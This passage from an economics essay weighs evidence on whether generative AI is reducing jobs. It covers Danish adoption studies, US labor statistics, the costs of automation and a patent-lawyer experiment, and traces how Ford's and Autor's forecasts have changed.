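If AI caused the decline in junior hiring, the decline should appear at firms that use AI. The American payroll data do not identify those firms, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could identify them in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours through December 2024, and compared adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release.

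They found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out changes larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Early-career employment had declined in several of these occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at the approximately 43 percent of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, adoption could explain only 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6 percentage point fall in the early-career share of employment.

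This is better evidence about cause than the American study offers, but the records end eighteen months before the ADP data do, and the survey covered chatbots, not later systems that carry out longer tasks on their own. The method also misses anything that affects adopters and non-adopters equally. If employers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, the comparison would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for wider effects by asking workers whether AI had changed their earnings. Of the non-users, 99.5 percent said it had not, but the survey did not include applicants who never got a job in these occupations.

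About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the technology had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting AI-written homework. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those whoFed changed had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to raise the average. The creation of new tasks that Autor describes was therefore under way by 2024, but mostly within existing jobs.

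### The whole labor market

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast. Its researchers use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, to calculate an index of how far the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release. If 2 percent of workers moved from clerical jobs to nursing and nothing else changed, the index would rise by 2 points. The researchers compare this shift with those that occurred as personal computers and the internet spread.

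The team's first report, in October 2025, found that the mix of jobs had been changing only about one percentage point faster than in the early internet years. Writing for Brookings, members of the team described the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an update on October 14, 2026 again found no clear effect on employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

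The commentator Dave Friedman objects that such an index cannot detect changes in the work itself. An accountant who spends half the day checking AI output is still an accountant in the survey. The index is also too coarse to settle the question about young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, where their employment fell by 11 percent. Together, these figures imply a loss of about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a national index, so Yale's finding and the payroll finding can both be right.

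The latest official figures show low unemployment and little hiring. In November 2026, unemployment fell a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the lower rate to people leaving the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Hourly pay had risen by 3 percent over the year and prices by about 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

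Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The shrinking labor force could also fit Ford's forecast if displaced workers had stopped looking for jobs, but retirement and lower immigration also shrink it. The share of all adults with a job was 59.3 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), the same as the 2015 average even though the population had aged.

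### Autor's investment test

In 2015, Autor doubted that computers were replacing highly skilled workers, because firms would then have been spending much more on computers. Investment in information processing equipment and software was only 3.5 percent of GDP in early 2014, about the same as in 1995.

Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, put the figure at about 4 percent by the first half of 2025. But he calculated that this spending accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in those six months. The official category also leaves out data center buildings, which count as structures. Rainey credited AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026.

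Because investment has risen, one of Autor's 2015 reasons for doubting that technology was replacing workers is now much weaker. But higher investment does not show that replacement is happening. Firms would also buy more computing power if AI made their staff more productive, or if they were building products that no worker had ever supplied. Much of the money comes from technology companies that are betting on future demand, which may not appear. Building the equipment also creates jobs. Low investment would be better evidence against replacement than high investment is for it, because AI probably could not replace skilled workers on a large scale without a great deal of hardware.

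Investment by the industries that employ skilled workers could stay flat even while AI took over some of those workers' tasks, because firms can rent AI. When a law firm rents AI by the month, it records an operating expense, and the investment appears in the accounts of the company that owns the servers.

### Why job losses might lag behind capability

Cost is one reason employers have not automated every task that a machine could do. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson and Damian Saccocio (2026) describe a study of about 1,000 tasks that computer vision might do. At the prices of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for all of them. A system that checks ingredients for spoilage costs about the same to build for a corner bakery as for a factory making 70 million loaves a year, but only the factory saves enough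 labor to pay for it.

Generative AI is much cheaper to start using, because one general model serves many customers. Checking its work is the larger expense. In a newer study that Thompson describes, experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found the best models' work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $50, while an AI does it for $2. Someone spends 15 minutes checking each result, at $12.50, and redoes the third that fail, which adds an average of $16.67 per task. The total is about $31, so the firm saves money, but it still needs 35 minutes of human work per task, more than half of what it needed before. If demand grows by about 70 percent as the price falls, the firm needs as many people as it did at the start. Redoing failed tasks costs more than the AI itself, so this obstacle to replacing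 workers weakens as models become more reliable.

Jobs also combine many tasks, as Autor had stressed. Radiologists, one of Ford's examples in 2015, are now the standard example of this. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, since software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. The software did become widespread, with more than 500 cleared products for medical imaging, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Yet the United States has a shortage of radiologists, partly because they also compare scans with patients' histories, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the reports, and partly because an aging population needs more scans. The later decline in bank teller jobs shows that a mix of tasks may protect a job only for a time.

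Employers may also use the time that AI saves for something other than cutting staff. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent at least some of the saved time on other job tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on training and reorganization long before the benefits appeared in economic statistics.

Finally, firms that want fewer people can wait for them to leave. If a company has 100 junior employees and 20 quit or are promoted each year, it can replace only half of them and have 90 after a year without dismissing anyone. The reduction is slow, especially when few people quit, as in the years after 2022. Applicants lose out, but they do not appear in layoff figures.

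## How Ford and Autor revised their views after generative AI

In 2015 Autor listed writing a persuasive paragraph among the things people can do without being able to explain how. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, now write persuasive paragraphs on request, though nobody gave them rules for persuasion. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage of human writing, and an algorithm slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model after each guess to make the correct word more likely. In later training, people or other programs score whole answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Those numbers store what the model learns, but its builders can't read them as a set of rules.

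Polanyi's paradox is still true of people, but it no longer stops engineers from automating a task. In *Expertise* (2025), for example, Autor and Thompson used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort job tasks into abstract, routine and manual ones, which takes judgment that a programmer would struggle to write down. They checked 100 of its answers and agreed with 89.

Language models therefore badly weaken Autor's 2015 judgment about what machines could do. They leave his argument from complementarity intact, but he could no longer use Polanyi's paradox to predict which tasks people would keep. In his later work, he examines how scarce the skills for the remaining tasks are.

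### Letting more people do expert work

In 2024 Autor proposed that AI could let people without elite training do work that usually requires an expert. His example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with an advanced degree who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, as only doctors once did. If AI supplied guidance and caught mistakes, more people could make expert decisions in medicine, law and software, and some of the middle-wage work lost to computers might return. Autor thought this was possible, depending on how people built and used the technology.

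Autor was also skeptical that machines would soon do everything. In *Expertise, Artificial Intelligence, and the Work of the Future*, a keynote in Singapore, Autor (2024) put a prediction that machines would do virtually all human tasks by 2034 next to photographs from 2021, including one of a young woman weaving a rug in India. Power looms had existed for over two centuries by then, so people can go on doing work that a machine could do, though often for very little money.

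Autor uses "expertise" to mean scarce knowledge or skill that a job requires and that supports its wage. Lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, compare crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but far fewer people can do the controller's job.

This definition raises a problem for the 2024 proposal. If a tool lets many more people do a doctor's work, patients and newcomers gain, but existing doctors will probably earn less because their work becomes less scarce.

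Experiments support the proposal only in part. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people, but a gap remained when they worked without it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran an experiment with 573 consultants on data science tasks outside their skills. Those given ChatGPT and trained to use it scored higher than the others, though not as high as expert data scientists. There was no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better afterwards without the tool.

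Workers gain little bargaining power from a skill they lose when the software subscription ends, because an employer can give the same tool to someone else. These experiments also leave out much of what matters for inequality. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that they provide little evidence about gaps between juniors and seniors, who usually do different tasks, or about cases where AI replaces the worker altogether.

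### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson's 2025 paper explains why the same technology can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did many routine tasks that computers could take over. Computers mostly relieved accounting clerks of simple bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. But computers took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left them counting, stocking and weighing.

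| 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers mostly took | The simpler ones | The harder ones |
| Number of jobs | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 31%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (up 175%) |
| Average hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) |

Inventory clerks started out earning more than accounting clerks and ended up earning about a third less.

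The theory assumes that people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that each worker must do all of a job's tasks that aren't automated. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If the easy tasks are automated instead, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people can enter.

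To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They used the words in each task's description to estimate how much expertise the task required. They counted a word as a sign of expertise if it was rare in ordinary writing and tended to appear in one particular field. Routine tasks fell from half of all tasks to less than a third. Relative pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones, and rose where they had been the simple ones. This helps explain why automation reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently lowering their pay.

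The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test based on routine tasks, the predicted effect on employment is clear only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations with extreme job losses. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming an elasticity of demand above one, so that a 10 percent fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 10 percent. The routine-task test also omits bank tellers, Autor's main example in 2015. GPT-4.1 had classified every task in their 1977 job description as routine, which left no other work whose expertise he and Thompson could measure.

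The model can't settle the dispute with Ford over the number of jobs, because it assumes that every occupation includes some simple tasks that machines never take over. Examples are greeting customers and boxing light goods, which Autor and Thompson describe as still at the frontier of automation. Their paper is therefore about how good jobs are and who can get them. In the model, every advance in automation increases total output but makes somebody worse off.

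### The patent lawyers

If AI drafts documents, lawyers may still have the job of judging the drafts, provided they can learn how. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Patents suit the question because their wording defines the owner's rights, and an unnecessary "must" or "essential" can narrow them.

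The experimenters randomly chose two-thirds of the lawyers to receive an AI drafting tool for three months. All the lawyers drafted part of a patent after about 10 days and another after about 90, and only those with the tool could use AI. At the end, everyone also corrected, without AI, a draft full of errors. Attorneys from a separate firm scored the work without knowing who had the tool.

AI raised drafting scores by 0.34 standard deviations (about 10 percentile points) after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90 days. In *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper, Park (2026) reports that lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved most. On the unaided task, however, experienced lawyers who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, while the juniors showed no average gain. In Google Research's *Does better work always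 mean better workers?*, Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko add that the juniors had more strong scores and more weak ones.

Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers to Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*. He thinks only lawyers who already understood the foundations of the work could use AI to deepen their skill. If he is right, the 2024 proposal depends on workers first completing a long apprenticeship, while the American payroll data show firms hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

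The finding about juniors is much less certain than the one about drafts. By Park's count, only 24 juniors completed the unaided task, and only seven of those had worked without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, twice the gain among experienced lawyers. The study might therefore have missed an equally large gain among juniors.

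A test at the start would have helped, because the final study measured unaided review only at the end. Autor's plan, registered before the experiment in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), had included reviewing drafts in both rounds. Nordqvist (2026) also notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that three months is too short to establish long-term effects on careers.

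Google ran the study of its own tool and paid the direct costs. Autor's six co-authors worked at Google, and all the firms did patent work for the company. According to the registered plan, the group with AI was twice as large as the other partly because of "Google product user acquisition goals". Blind scoring protects the grades from favoritism, and the result for juniors does little to promote the tool. Still, Google had a commercial interest in the product, and other tools might affect learning differently.

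### Autor on the China shock

Autor told Lichtenberg that he expects AI to eliminate some specialties and create others. He fears that people who lose the old careers will generally be unable to take up the new ones, and this worries him more than a net loss of jobs.

This is close to what he, Dorn and Hanson had found about Chinese imports. In the American labor markets most exposed to those imports, wages and labor force participation stayed low for at least a decade. Some economists, including Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, have warned that AI could have a similar effect. Autor rejects the comparison. He said on a podcast that Chinese competition was a "pure negative competitive shock" to American firms, whereas AI will make firms more productive.

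Autor's objection is more convincing about total employment than about the workers who lose their careers. A furniture factory that loses its customers to imports closes, and the shops and suppliers around it suffer too, while a law firm that adopts AI may grow, hire other staff or lower its prices. But a paralegal whose specialty disappears can't necessarily move into the jobs the firm's success creates, and Autor himself warns that most such people won't.

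Autor wants to influence which kind of AI companies build. In 2023 he, Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson proposed that the government tax labor and equipment more equally, so that firms would have less tax incentive to replace workers. They also proposed public funding for research on tools that complement workers. These measures can help only where a firm could realistically choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them.

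### Ford from 2021 to 2026

Ford published *Rule of the Robots* in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. In it he called AI the "electricity of intelligence", meaning that it would become a utility that every industry relies on. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, he thought the safest jobs were those that depend on creativity, complex relationships with people, or dexterity. Most of the experts he had surveyed thought that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task a person can, was at least half a century away.

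Generative AI soon made creativity look like a much weaker defense against automation. In *Rule of the Robots*, a review written five years after Ford's book, the blogger Bidrohi (2026) concluded that Ford had underestimated how quickly AI would advance and overestimated the severity of some of the immediate economic effects.

The new edition of *Rise of the Robots* came out on June 2, 2026, and kept the subtitle *Technology and the Threat of a Jobless Future*. Ford said he had extensively updated it to cover generative AI, robotics and their effects on the job market, with a focus on what individuals and society can do.

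Ford kept the claim that a technology used everywhere leaves displaced workers with no other jobs to move to. In the pb.pl interview *Początek końca kapitalizmu?* (2026), he said it was hard to imagine which new jobs could make up for change on this scale, and that in the long run a significant part of society will inevitably be unable to find traditional work. He also repeated his warning that if firms all automate at once, they will lose their customers, which he said could be the beginning of the end of capitalism. The replies from 2015 about falling prices and spending by owners still apply.

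Ford no longer thought human-level AI was distant. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an August 2026 article for the magazine In These Times, he reported that many leading experts expected it within roughly five years. He quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within a few years. He also quoted Jim Farley, the head of Ford Motor Company, who expected AI to replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. These two predictions are weak evidence because executives know their own plans but not what new work other firms will create, and those who sell AI have a reason to describe it as powerful.

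Ford has more recently argued that AI companies will seek a return on their investments by automating jobs. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025. Ford cites the startup Mechanize, which aims to automate all human labor and describes its potential market as the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn.

His figures suggest that investors could do well without anything so drastic. The $410 billion is about 2.3 percent of American pay. If employers paid AI companies a quarter of what they saved on wages, the companies could collect $410 billion a year by replacing work worth about 9 percent of American pay. They would need to replace less if they also sold tools that make existing staff more productive. That would be a very large disruption, but most people would still have jobs.

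### Until models learn on the job

In August 2026 Ford also added a condition to his forecast, saying that AI won't take most jobs until models can learn on the job. A typical language model's internal numbers stop changing when training ends. It can consult notes and earlier conversations, but a year of work at a firm doesn't change the model itself. By contrast, a new employee gradually learns which customers complain, which instructions to ignore and whom to ask about an odd invoice.

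If models must also learn by doing the work, the detailed records of past work that Ford relied on in his 2015 test are often not enough. This condition brings him closer to Autor's view of tacit knowledge, but Ford treats it as a limit of current technology that engineers may overcome.

The condition delays Ford's forecast. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against it, since models have not yet met the condition. This reasoning risks repeating his defense of *The Triple Revolution*, that a failed prediction was merely early.

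But it could also make the forecast easier to test than "eventually" did, if Ford specified what counts as learning on the job. Suppose a firm uses an AI system in its accounts department, and after six months the system handles the firm's unusual cases much better than on its first day, without engineers retraining it. If such systems became cheap and common and employment still stayed roughly steady for years, Ford would be wrong. Without an agreed threshold and a time limit, he could reply that the models hadn't learned enough or that employers needed longer.

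### Where they agree and where they differ

Ford and Autor now both expect AI to disrupt skilled work, including professions that take years to enter. They also expect its gains to be shared unequally. Ford stresses the divide between those who own the technology and those who live on wages, while Autor's recent work is mostly about divides among workers.

Ford and Autor still disagree about how many jobs there will be. Ford expects too few in the long run for retraining to succeed. Autor thinks new specialties will appear as old ones disappear, so retraining could work, but his warning about displaced workers implies that it often won't, especially for people who would have to start again in mid-career. The consultants could do data science only while using ChatGPT, which suggests that AI won't automatically make retraining easier.

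In 2015 Ford proposed a basic income, and he now says a new social contract will become inevitable. Autor would rather steer the technology toward assisting workers, which would preserve their wages and the scarcity of their skills. Ford's point about money is a serious problem for that plan, because a company may charge far more for a complete replacement for a $60,000 employee than for a tool that assists one. A basic income would still pay people who were replaced, but it would not restore an experienced accountant's career or former salary.
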